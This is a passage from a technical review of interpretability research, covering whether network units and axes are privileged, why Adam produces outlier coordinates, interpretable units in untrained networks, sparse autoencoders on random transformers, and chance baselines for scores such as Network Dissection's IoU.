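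For example, suppose two factors vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A unit that encodes one of them has to add a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, so its average squared activation is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. If the two units instead encode the factors' sum and difference, each divided by √2, both values can go as low as −√2. Each unit then has to add √2, so its average squared activation is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, which is 75% higher for the same information.

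A unit that mixes two factors needs a larger constant because both factors can take extreme values together. Their sum is lowest, for example, when both are at −1. If the factors never took extreme values together, so that their joint values filled a circle instead of a square, every axis would need the same constant and mixing would require no extra activation. The argument therefore depends on how factors occur together in the data. It also fits ordinary image classifiers only loosely. ReLU keeps their activations non-negative, but their training usually penalises large weights, not large activations. However, *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* reports simulations in which the two constraints together promote the same separation in deeper, nonlinear networks.

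Another possible reason is that some axes help the network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while rewarding or penalising similarity to the axes of a reference network. For every layer they tested, the networks rewarded for similarity classified images more accurately than those penalised for it (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, their similarity measure covers the whole population of units as well as individual ones, so the penalised networks may have lost useful information as well as useful axes. Rewarding similarity to a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two effects.

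### Whether different networks choose the same axes

If the task determines the best axes, networks that learn it separately should end up with similar units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of the task. The idea is that a hard task has few good solutions, so networks that solve it have little room to differ.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. The connecting layer could only reorder and rescale units. Across 32 pairs of networks with an average accuracy of 91.3%, the joined networks lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested, so the units of the two networks corresponded reasonably well. But a connecting layer that could mix units freely removed nearly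 all of the loss, which means many units in one network matched a combination of units in the other.

Godfrey and colleagues ran the same test on vision transformers by joining pairs of them between blocks. Renumbering and rescaling the units led to large losses, which they had expected because the blocks don't end in an activation function.

Brown and colleagues are more sceptical about convergence. They paired the units of two networks as well as possible and measured how strongly the paired units' activations varied together. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Trained units may still have something in common, because untrained units may match easily by responding to simple properties such as brightness. But the results are strong evidence against a single set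 of axes that every network reaches. Together with the failed rotations described earlier, they suggest that a network depends on its own axes, although other axes would have served equally well.

Small early differences may determine which axes a network uses. When Brown and colleagues gave two ConvNeXt networks the same first two blocks, froze those blocks and trained the rest separately, the later units matched much better. The same happened with vision transformers. The residual connections seem to carry the early blocks' axes through the network. So units in different ConvNeXt networks can correspond even though random axes match more concepts than the units do.

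### Axes that come from the optimiser

In large language models, a few coordinates of the transformer's residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, although the coordinates should be interchangeable by the symmetry argument. If the features behind these large values pointed in random directions, their size would be spread over all the coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a cut-off, they used kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are far larger than the rest. Activations spread over random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, but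 it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

They tested three possible causes:

- LayerNorm, the step that rescales the activations before each layer, treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike left the extreme values in place.
- Computers round numbers, which might make it useful to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the finished model changed its performance only minutely.
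- Training itself might need fixed axes. The researchers trained one model with a random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and another with a different rotation at every read and write. Both performed as well as the original. With different rotations, the extreme values almost disappeared.

This left Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so if two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1, it changes the first ten times as much. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so its first step would change both weights equally. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

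Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested it directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it. They used such a small model because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The difference in kurtosis is large enough to establish Adam as the cause in that model, although larger models may have additional causes.

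An axis can therefore be special without having a meaning. Kurtosis shows that a few coordinates are unusually large, but it doesn't show what they represent. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with the large coordinates, but they don't know how Adam would cause this. The models with rotations worked equally well, so alignment in the residual stream looks like a side effect of training that the network doesn't need.

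### Rotating language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for meaning as well as size. They rotated the residual streams of 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen-3. They compared the axes with three kinds of target: the units of other language models, human brain activity during reading, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each target, they found the one axis whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation on new sentences or words.

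| Target | Unit axes | Random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. Unit axes did better in all 12 comparisons between models and in all 12 models in both brain experiments. Their advantage for linguistic properties ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes the senses, and they did better in at least nine of the 12 models for each type of property. When all the units were used together to predict a property, the weight was also more concentrated in a few units than it was after a random rotation.

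These results are evidence against the idea that residual coordinates are completely arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues found no such advantage in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, but they compared scores for written explanations, which may be too imprecise to detect a difference of this size.

Adam's large coordinates could produce some of the advantage. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, a random rotation mixes it into every axis. The rotated axes then resemble one another, and fewer of them can match a specific target, even if the original units had no special meaning. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence and some final tokens, whose enormous activations had inflated their results. This reduces the problem, but large coordinates at the remaining tokens could still contribute. Giving every coordinate the same variance before rotating would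 help test for this.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the *best* rotation for each target. On held-out data it scored well above the unit axes in every model, and a single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as separate ones. Most of the linguistic information therefore lies between the unit axes, as the third view predicts. However, like the weighted combinations in *Net2Vec*, an optimised rotation doesn't show that the network itself uses those directions.

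The advantage of unit axes develops during training. De Varda and colleagues ran the test that is missing for AlexNet. They rotated Pythia models of five sizes at successive stages of training and compared pairs that had started from different random weights. The average advantage was 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

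They suggest that the residual stream's coordinates get their meaning from the MLP neurons. If Adam leads a coordinate to receive most of its input from a few neurons, that coordinate may respond to the same inputs as those neurons. This would connect the optimiser's effect to that of the activation function, but they haven't tested it.

### Preferred axes in brains

Neuroscientists have the same dispute about single cells and populations. Many of their standard methods compare only the distances between responses, which a rotation doesn't change, so these methods can't detect preferred axes. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues developed methods that can detect them, including the matching procedure that de Varda and colleagues later used. They found consistent axes between individuals and between artificial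 networks with different architectures and learning objectives. Axes were also consistent between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision.

De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes come much closer to the best possible rotation in sensory areas of the brain and in vision networks than in language models. They propose that language requires the same units to represent grammar, meaning and context at once, which would favour mixing. The activation function is a simpler possible explanation, since their language results come from residual streams, which have no activation function, while the firing rates of biological neurons, like the outputs of ReLU units, can't be negative. Rotating the MLP neurons of the same language models would help decide between these explanations.

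Khosla and colleagues report that the preferred axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, which is similar to the energy argument in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. But an axis that two systems share isn't necessarily interpretable, since two brains could share one that no one can name. An interpretable unit, such as a clear lamp detector, could also exist in only one network.

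## Whether untrained networks contain interpretable units

Under Hypothesis 2, concepts line up with units because of learning, so a network that has learned nothing should have few interpretable units. Researchers can test this by scoring the units of a network with random weights, or by training a sparse autoencoder on that network and scoring the autoencoder's latents.

In an untrained network, a unit is close to a random direction. Suppose a layer computes *h* = *Wa*, where *a* is the vector of the previous layer's activations and every weight in *W* is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Rotating the output by a matrix *Q* gives *QWa*, and the weights in *QW* have the same distribution as those in *W*. Before the activation function, the units are therefore statistically no different from any other set of perpendicular axes. The activation function singles out the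 unit axes, but it treats every unit alike and contains no information about objects such as lamps or faces. If untrained networks have many interpretable units, interpretable directions must be common even without learning.

### Face-selective units in a random AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested an AlexNet with random weights, but they don't discuss how many detectors it had. It probably had few or no object detectors, because those emerged only after training began. Textures may be easy enough to match even with random weights, since some still matched random axes in the trained network's conv5 layer.

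Neuroscientists also study random networks to learn whether the brain's face-selective cells need visual experience to develop. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, used AlexNet as a model of the visual system. They drew the weights of its five convolutional layers at random, discarded the layers above and recorded how units in the last convolutional layer, conv5, responded to greyscale images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The categories matched in brightness, contrast, size and position, so these properties could not distinguish faces from the other images. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to the 200 face images than to the images in any other category (P < 0.001 in a rank-sum test).

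In 100 random networks, an average of 250 conv5 units (0.58%) passed the selectivity test. The share was 0.008% in the first layer, 0.05% in the second and 0.49% in the third, so selectivity seems to require several layers of processing.

Chance doesn't explain this result, because it would produce at most about 22 face-selective units in a layer of 43,264. A unit whose responses had nothing to do with the category would pass the selection test at most once in 2,000 tries. The preference also held for faces that the researchers had not used to select the units, including photographs from other collections and computer-generated faces. The units responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, and the same was true of "texform" faces, which keep the texture of a face but destroy its overall shape. The units therefore depend on the arrangement of the whole face and not just on its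 parts.

### What counts as a face-selective unit

Baek and colleagues counted 43,264 units because they treated each position in each channel's 13-by-13 map as a separate unit, whereas Bau and colleagues counted a whole channel as one. Baek and colleagues separated the positions because the same filter could respond most strongly to different stimuli at different positions.

With 250 face-selective units in 256 channels, each channel has on average about one face-selective position out of 169. The number of these units did not differ significantly between channels, so no channel specialised in faces. A channel that is face-selective at only one position would almost certainly fail Network Dissection's test, which combines all positions. Individual units stayed face-selective over a fairly wide range of face sizes, positions and rotations, but the result doesn't show that an untrained AlexNet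 has a face detector of the kind Bau and colleagues counted.

Units with weak preferences can also pass the test. One way to measure a preference is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen face activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image from another category. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means perfect separation. With 200 images per category, a unit needs an AUROC of only about 0.6 to reach P < 0.001. With 2,000 images per category, it would need about 0.53, so more units in the same network would pass.

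Gale and colleagues warn that different measures of selectivity give different estimates, and that this has led researchers to different conclusions about when networks learn selective units. A difference in average response, as in the face experiment, is much easier to achieve than a reliable match with a concept.

Baek and colleagues also compared the random units with 158 face-selective neurons from monkeys, using an index that divides the difference between average responses to faces and non-faces by the spread of the responses. The two groups didn't differ significantly on a rank-sum test (P = 0.08), but they did on a second test that is sensitive to the whole shape of a distribution (P = 0.0002). The random units typically prefer faces about as strongly as the neurons do, but the strength of that preference is distributed differently in the two groups.

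### Why random weights prefer faces

Baek and colleagues' explanation closely resembles the cluster argument for Hypothesis 1. They suggest that objects with a simple, consistent shape form clusters in the network's responses, and that clustered objects are more likely to have units that prefer them. To test this, they looked for units selective for each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet and found such units for 39 classes. For each class, they calculated a silhouette index, which compares how close the class's images are to one another with how far they are from other classes, and has a maximum of 1 for a perfectly isolated cluster. Classes with a higher index tended to have more selective units (*r* = 0.59), and classes below 0.036 had none.

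If all six categories in the face experiment formed tight clusters with no preferred orientation, nearly every unit would be selective for some category, and about a sixth would be selective for faces. Only 0.58% of units were face-selective, which suggests that the categories overlap heavily in conv5's responses. The 961 ImageNet classes with no selective units also count against the idea that almost any direction detects something.

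Faces were only one of several categories that had selective units. In one set of counts, 772 units were selective for horns, 465 for faces and 7 for hands. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the approach to nine object categories, including monitors and beds, again at conv5 of an AlexNet with random weights.

The selective units carry usable information. Baek and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate faces from other images using only the responses of the 465 face-selective units, and it did about as well as one using all 43,264 units. A classifier using units selective for the other categories also did comparably well, but one using units with no preference did not. Information about faces is therefore available in several groups of units, not only the face-selective ones.

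The researchers varied the size of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value to check whether their result depended on it. The number of face-selective units hardly changed. This check is weaker than it seems because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. Apart from the effect of the constants that each layer adds, rescaling all the weights doesn't change the ranking of images by each unit's activation, and a rank-sum test uses only that ranking.

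### How training changes the face units

If learning creates face-selective units, trained networks should have more of them than untrained ones. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNets on three sets of images. The first had 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, the second was ordinary ImageNet, and the third added the experiment's face images to ImageNet as an extra class. The table gives the number of face-selective units they pooled for each comparison.

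| Training images | Face-selective units | Average selectivity compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | – |
| ImageNet without faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet with a class of faces | 3,585 | Higher |

Even the networks that learned to recognise faces had fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones. Baek and colleagues propose that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and removes the weakly tuned ones. The networks trained on images that included a class of faces detected faces better than the untrained ones, and those trained without faces did worse.

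Bau and colleagues found the reverse for concept detectors, whose number grew during training. The two results are compatible because the tests have very different thresholds. Random weights produce many slight preferences, which a rank-sum test can detect. Training replaces some of them with fewer, stronger responses, which are strong enough for Network Dissection to detect. So Hypothesis 2 is wrong if it means that untrained units can't have meaningful preferences, but the face experiment doesn't contradict the claim that good detectors have to be learned.

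### Number-selective units

*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), from the same research group, reported units that respond most to a particular number of objects. The group showed images of between 1 and 30 dots to an AlexNet. They had made this network by randomly shuffling the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, so it was not untrained in the usual sense. Shuffling destroys the patterns the filters had learned but keeps the values of the weights, so a layer that had developed a few very large weights would still have them.

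KAIST, the South Korean institute where the group works, attributes such abilities to the "statistical complexity" of the network's layered connections. The group's more specific explanation is that units tuned to a number combine other units whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. For example, suppose one unit rises quickly and then levels off, while another falls slowly at first and then quickly:

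| Number of dots | 1 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Falling unit | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 7 |

Random weights easily produce units whose responses rise or fall with the number of dots in a picture, because a picture with more dots usually contains more of whatever a filter responds to. A later unit that happens to give positive weights to one rising unit and one falling unit can respond most to 15 dots, although neither of its inputs prefers 15.

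The main reason to doubt that untrained networks contain units that detect number is that number usually varies together with continuous quantities such as area and density, as Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) note in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*. If all dots are the same size, ten dots cover twice as much area as five, so a unit that responds to area will also appear to respond to number. Jang and colleagues used three sets of dot images to guard against this confusion.

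However, using several sets of images solves the problem only if the test can detect a unit that responds differently to them. Earlier work on number units in a *trained* image network required a significant effect of number and no significant effect of the image set. With few images, a real effect of area can easily miss significance, and the unit is then counted as a pure number unit. That work used 336 images for 37,632 units, and critics found that the count of number-selective units dropped drastically as they added images. Adding images makes this number test harder to pass, whereas it would make the face test easier, so the share of selective units in both cases depends partly on the number of images.

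### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

For language models, the most direct comparison is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by Heap, Lawson and colleagues. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
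- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training
- a model in which they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers
- a similar model in which they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest
- a control, which kept all the trained weights but replaced the embedding of each word or word fragment (token) with new random noise every time the token occurred

Training changes the size of a network's weights as well as their pattern. When Heap and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, they therefore matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In several respects, the resulting models were more like the trained model than the step-0 model was, particularly in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Researchers who compare a trained model only with step 0 could therefore mistake a difference in scale for a difference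 in what the network has learned.

The SAEs used the TopK design, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text and chose 100 of its latents at random to score. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it strongly. It then used the explanation to predict whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. Heap and colleagues report the result as an AUROC, where 0.5 again means chance and 1 means perfect.

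In Pythia-6.9B, these results overlapped for the trained model and the three random versions, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively poorly in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, but the gap was narrower in larger models. On the usual measures of how well an SAE rebuilds activations, the random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two model sizes the researchers checked.

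In Pythia-1B they also tried cruder SAEs, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token. These were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their explanation scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs. The score is therefore insensitive both to how good an SAE is and to whether the network has learned anything.

The control shows what the score does respond to. It has trained weights, but the same token never gets the same embedding twice, and its latents score near chance. The random versions have no trained layers, but each token always starts from the same embedding, and their latents score well. Consistent token identities are evidently enough for a good score. (The control can't show what trained layers would contribute on their own, because noise is so unlike their normal input that they may not compute anything useful from it.)

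### Single words and broader concepts

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of random models to be simpler than those of trained models, and in their examples they were. At layer 20 of a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent is active on the fragment "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". Another is active on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a passage about Christian leaders. In the step-0 model, one latent responds to "trainers", whether the word means shoes or simulators for training people. At layer 8 of the trained model, by contrast, the explanation for one latent describes nouns and phrases related to economic development, and it is active on "Authority" as well as "Development".

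To measure this difference, the researchers calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits. If half of a latent's activation falls on "Development" and a quarter each on "Authority" and "growth", the entropy is 1.5 bits. An even spread over eight tokens gives 3 bits. The calculation uses the same strongly activating passages as the explanations.

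In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so later latents were less tied to particular tokens. Latents in the random models tended to have lower entropy and didn't become more complex in later layers. The average explanation scores don't show this difference.

High entropy alone doesn't make a latent abstract. The control had the highest entropy because its latents were active on unrelated tokens. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against explanation score for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the random models, explanation scores fell as activation spread over more tokens. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. A single explanation covers the many different words that such a latent responds to, which is much better evidence of a learned concept than a high score alone.

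The measure can also miss latents that depend on meaning or context. A latent for an abstract meaning would have low entropy if English nearly always expressed that meaning with the same word. A latent that distinguished "Christian" as a religion from "Christian" as a first name would have an entropy of 0, even though making that distinction requires context. Comparing how a latent responds to the same token in different contexts would identify such cases.

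### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues propose two reasons why an SAE can find interpretable latents in a network with random weights. The network may preserve sparse structure already in its input, or it may add to that structure.

The first proposal is easy to prove for a single layer without an activation function. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many concepts, most of them zero, and each column of *D* is one concept's direction. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

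*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The concepts have new directions, the columns of *WD*, but *z* is the same sparse list as before. Small random noise in the input doesn't change the argument.

A random layer preserves a direction for each concept but can make the concepts harder to separate. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the directions for lamps, faces and grass were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose *W* adds the second coordinate to the first. The directions become (1, 0), (0.37, 0.87) and (−1.37, −0.87). There are still three directions, and an input with only a lamp still lies along the lamp direction. However, lamps and faces now have a cosine of about 0.4 instead of −0.5, so they interfere positively and are harder to separate.

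The proof doesn't apply to networks with activation functions, so Heap and colleagues used simulations. In one, they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network with a ReLU layer. When plotted, the inputs formed three arms, one for each feature. The outputs still formed arms, with fewer points between them, which suggested that the network might even have increased the sparsity.

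Heap and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with artificial data that had 512 features in 256 dimensions and an average of five active at a time. An SAE with enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty recovered these features almost perfectly. This task is much easier than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, which had far more features in fewer dimensions. For comparison, Heap and colleagues also generated normally distributed data with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. They passed both kinds of data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs.

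As expected, SAEs needed much less total activation for inputs with sparse features than for the comparison inputs at the same explained variance. The gap nearly disappeared for the outputs. SAEs could reconstruct both kinds of output fairly sparsely, even though one kind came from data without sparse features. This supports the second proposal, because an SAE may find sparse structure that the random network introduced.

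Heap and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the same procedure to GloVe vectors (a widely used set of word embeddings) and the embeddings of Pythia models. The GloVe vectors' advantage over matching random data was smaller than in the artificial example, and passing either the vectors or the random data through a random network made sparse reconstruction easier. The researchers conclude that both effects are plausible and leave open which one explains the results on full transformers.

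The single-token latents favour preservation. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, and exactly one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary is present at each position, so the list of tokens present is extremely sparse. The embedding matrix plays the role of *D* by giving every token its own direction, even when the embeddings are random. Each layer then adds to the residual stream without erasing the embedding, so the token remains readable in later layers. An SAE can therefore find a "papers" latent even if the network adds no structure of its own. Added sparsity could explain good reconstruction scores, but not why the latents correspond so neatly to words.

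This may also explain why random models score better as they get larger. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*. With random embeddings, the cosine between a token and the nearest of the other 50,000 would typically be about 0.19 in Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, and about 0.07 in Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096. Tokens interfere less in the larger model, so a latent can respond more cleanly to one of them. Heap and colleagues offer a different explanation, that larger SAEs have more specific latents, and both could be true.

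These latents may still be genuine. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network performs a basic computation, passing on the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation faithfully. They object to treating a high average score as proof that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

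### Tests that separate trained from random networks

Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores effectively distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues say this agrees with their own results, in which random versions of small Pythia models also scored relatively low.

Dictionary size may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An SAE with about 4,000 latents, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, can't give every token in a large vocabulary its own latent, while an SAE with 262,144 latents, like the one used for Pythia-6.9B, has enough for several per token. But when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary for Pythia-160M from 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream, or from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents, the model versions stayed in the same order.

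Which activations the SAE is trained on may matter more. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of MLP neurons. In a random model, each of those neurons applies an activation function to an arbitrary mixture of its inputs, whereas the residual stream contains the token's embedding directly. Training SAEs on the MLP neurons of large random models would test whether this accounts for the difference.

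Chess models show the clearest difference between trained and untrained networks. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers trained on chess games and on transformers with random weights. Heap and colleagues report that the SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from the trained models, and suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are rare and its sparse structure matches their meaning. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare but meaningful whenever it occurs, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

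Language also differs from chess and photographs in that the token itself often supplies the label being tested, so a network can score well by passing its input along. In chess, a single move in the record doesn't reveal whether a knight is attacking two pieces. That depends on where every piece involved stands after all the earlier moves, which a random network can't reliably work out. Similarly, no individual pixel in a photograph indicates a lamp. This would explain why random networks can match trained ones on explanations of words but probably have few good object detectors. A random baseline is most informative when the concept requires computation, because a trained network can then outperform it only by having learned something.

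## How much of an interpretability score chance and data structure would produce

Random transformers got nearly the same explanation scores as trained ones, so a score means little unless we know how high it would be without the structure a researcher is looking for. Network Dissection has the same problem because its scores are low. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* argues that Network Dissection's labels are often based on small positive IoUs, which might be coincidences.

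### The IoU of two unrelated masks

Suppose a unit is active on a share *t* of all locations and a concept covers a share *p*. If the two are independent, they coincide on *tp* of the locations and together cover *t* + *p* − *tp*. The IoU we should expect by chance is therefore about

*tp* ÷ (*t* + *p* − *tp*) = *t* ÷ (1 + *t*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

The denominator on the right is never below 1, so the chance level never exceeds *t*. Swapping *t* and *p* shows that it never exceeds *p* either. Network Dissection sets *t* at 0.005, so unrelated masks score at most 0.005 on average, which is an eighth of the 0.04 cut-off.

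The highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger. This rules out not only concepts that cover more than 12.5% of locations, as noted earlier, but also those that cover less than 0.02%. Between these limits, the cut-off is much stricter for common concepts than for rare ones:

| Share of locations the concept covers | IoU expected by chance | Share of the unit's active area that must show the concept to reach 0.04 | Multiple of the chance overlap |
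|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 81% | 8 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 12% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 5% | 46 |

Broden's 11 colours each cover 9% of the pixels on average. A detector for a common colour must be active on almost nothing else, while a detector for a rare object can have 95% of its active area on other things. This may be why conv5 had only one colour detector.

These figures assume that *t* is 0.005 in the images included in the sum, which are only those with a label in the concept's category. About a tenth of the images have texture labels, so a unit active only on those would have a *t* of about 0.05 there, ten times the assumed value. Even then, an average texture covers only 1/47 of the texture images, or 2.1%, so the chance level would be 0.015, which is too low for coincidence to explain a typical texture detector.

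### Searching for the best label

An average can hide chance matches, and Network Dissection can produce many of them because it compares 256 units with 1,197 concepts, which makes 306,432 pairs. If researchers tested each pair for significance at the usual 5% level, about 15,000 unrelated pairs would pass, or 60 per unit. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below about 0.00000016.

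Chance affects the scores of rare concepts most, because a few images can decide them. Roughly 17,800 images have a scene label, with an average of 38 images per label. To reach an IoU of 0.04 for a scene with 38 images, a unit must be active on 13% of their area, compared with its usual 0.5%. Suppose the unit's activity is very concentrated, covering half the area of one image in every hundred and nothing elsewhere. It would have to respond to at least ten of the 38 images, when we would expect 0.4 by chance. The probability is less than one in 100 billion, so even 306,432 attempts should produce no such match.

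Chance alone would therefore produce almost no concept detectors. But a null model that assumes a unit's activity is independent of the concept is too weak, because almost any function of an image's content correlates with some concept. Suppose grass covers 3% of all pixels, and a unit responds to any finely textured green patch. If the unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, half of them on grass and the rest on hedges and carpets, its IoU for grass is 0.25 ÷ (0.5 + 3 − 0.25) = 0.077. This is 18 times the chance level and nearly twice the cut-off, although the unit doesn't distinguish grass from other finely textured green things.

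The random rotations of conv5 are a more realistic null model than independence, because they change only the axes and keep the images, the layer and the search for the best label. Independence predicts no detectors, but the rotated axes still matched a quarter as many concepts as the original units did.

### Longer labels

A larger set of possible descriptions gives each unit more chances of a good match. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combined Broden's labels with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using 1,105 labels and the usual 0.5% activation level. Their search extended each of the ten best formulas with every available label, kept the ten best results and repeated. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹).

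The p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. A search for formulas of up to ten labels includes the single labels, so the mean score could not have fallen. The search also tries roughly 300,000 formulas per unit, compared with 1,105 in the single-label search.

A low score is easy to improve by adding a label. If joining a new label with OR adds *a* pixels to the overlap and *b* pixels to the union, the IoU rises whenever *a* ÷ *b* is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, a label helps if it adds more than one pixel inside the unit's mask for every 20 outside it. An unrelated label adds about one for every 200, so it would lower the score. But a label that overlaps with the mask ten times as much as chance predicts would raise it, and many units will have several such labels among the 1,105.

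Mu and Andreas list their units in numerical order, without selecting good examples. Of the first 33, 24 pass the 0.04 cut-off with a single label, and all 33 pass with a three-label formula, so the cut-off no longer separates detectors from other units. Longer formulas also increase the number of unique detectors. With single labels, only 42% of the labels found belonged to just one unit, but with ten-label formulas every unit had its own formula.

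Some longer formulas are clearly better descriptions. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, but a formula listing several kinds of sports ground scores 0.17. For unit 4, "courthouse" scores 0.025 and "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom" scores 0.049. Mu and Andreas conclude that unit 4 responds to two unrelated things, columns and chandeliers. They judged that, in a random sample of 128 units, 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones.

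Long formulas scored higher than short ones, but this doesn't show that units are special, because the comparison didn't include random directions. Running the same search on rotated axes would show how much of the increase comes from the flexibility of the formulas.

Mu and Andreas's second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, shows why an IoU has to be compared with its chance level. They counted a unit in this network as active whenever its activation was above zero, so *t* could be large. Unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, more than three times that of the sports-ground unit. Its formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which must be true of most sentence pairs. When a formula is nearly always true, *p* is close to 1 and the chance level is close to *t*, so any unit active on 59% of the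 pairs would score about 0.59. Mu and Andreas mark the meaning of unit 473 as unclear.

### Control tasks and random networks

Researchers who train probes have a similar problem. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the layer may represent the property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself from the training examples. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses this with a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe reaches 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the arbitrary labels, the 95% is poor evidence that the layer represents grammar. The five-point difference is a better measure.

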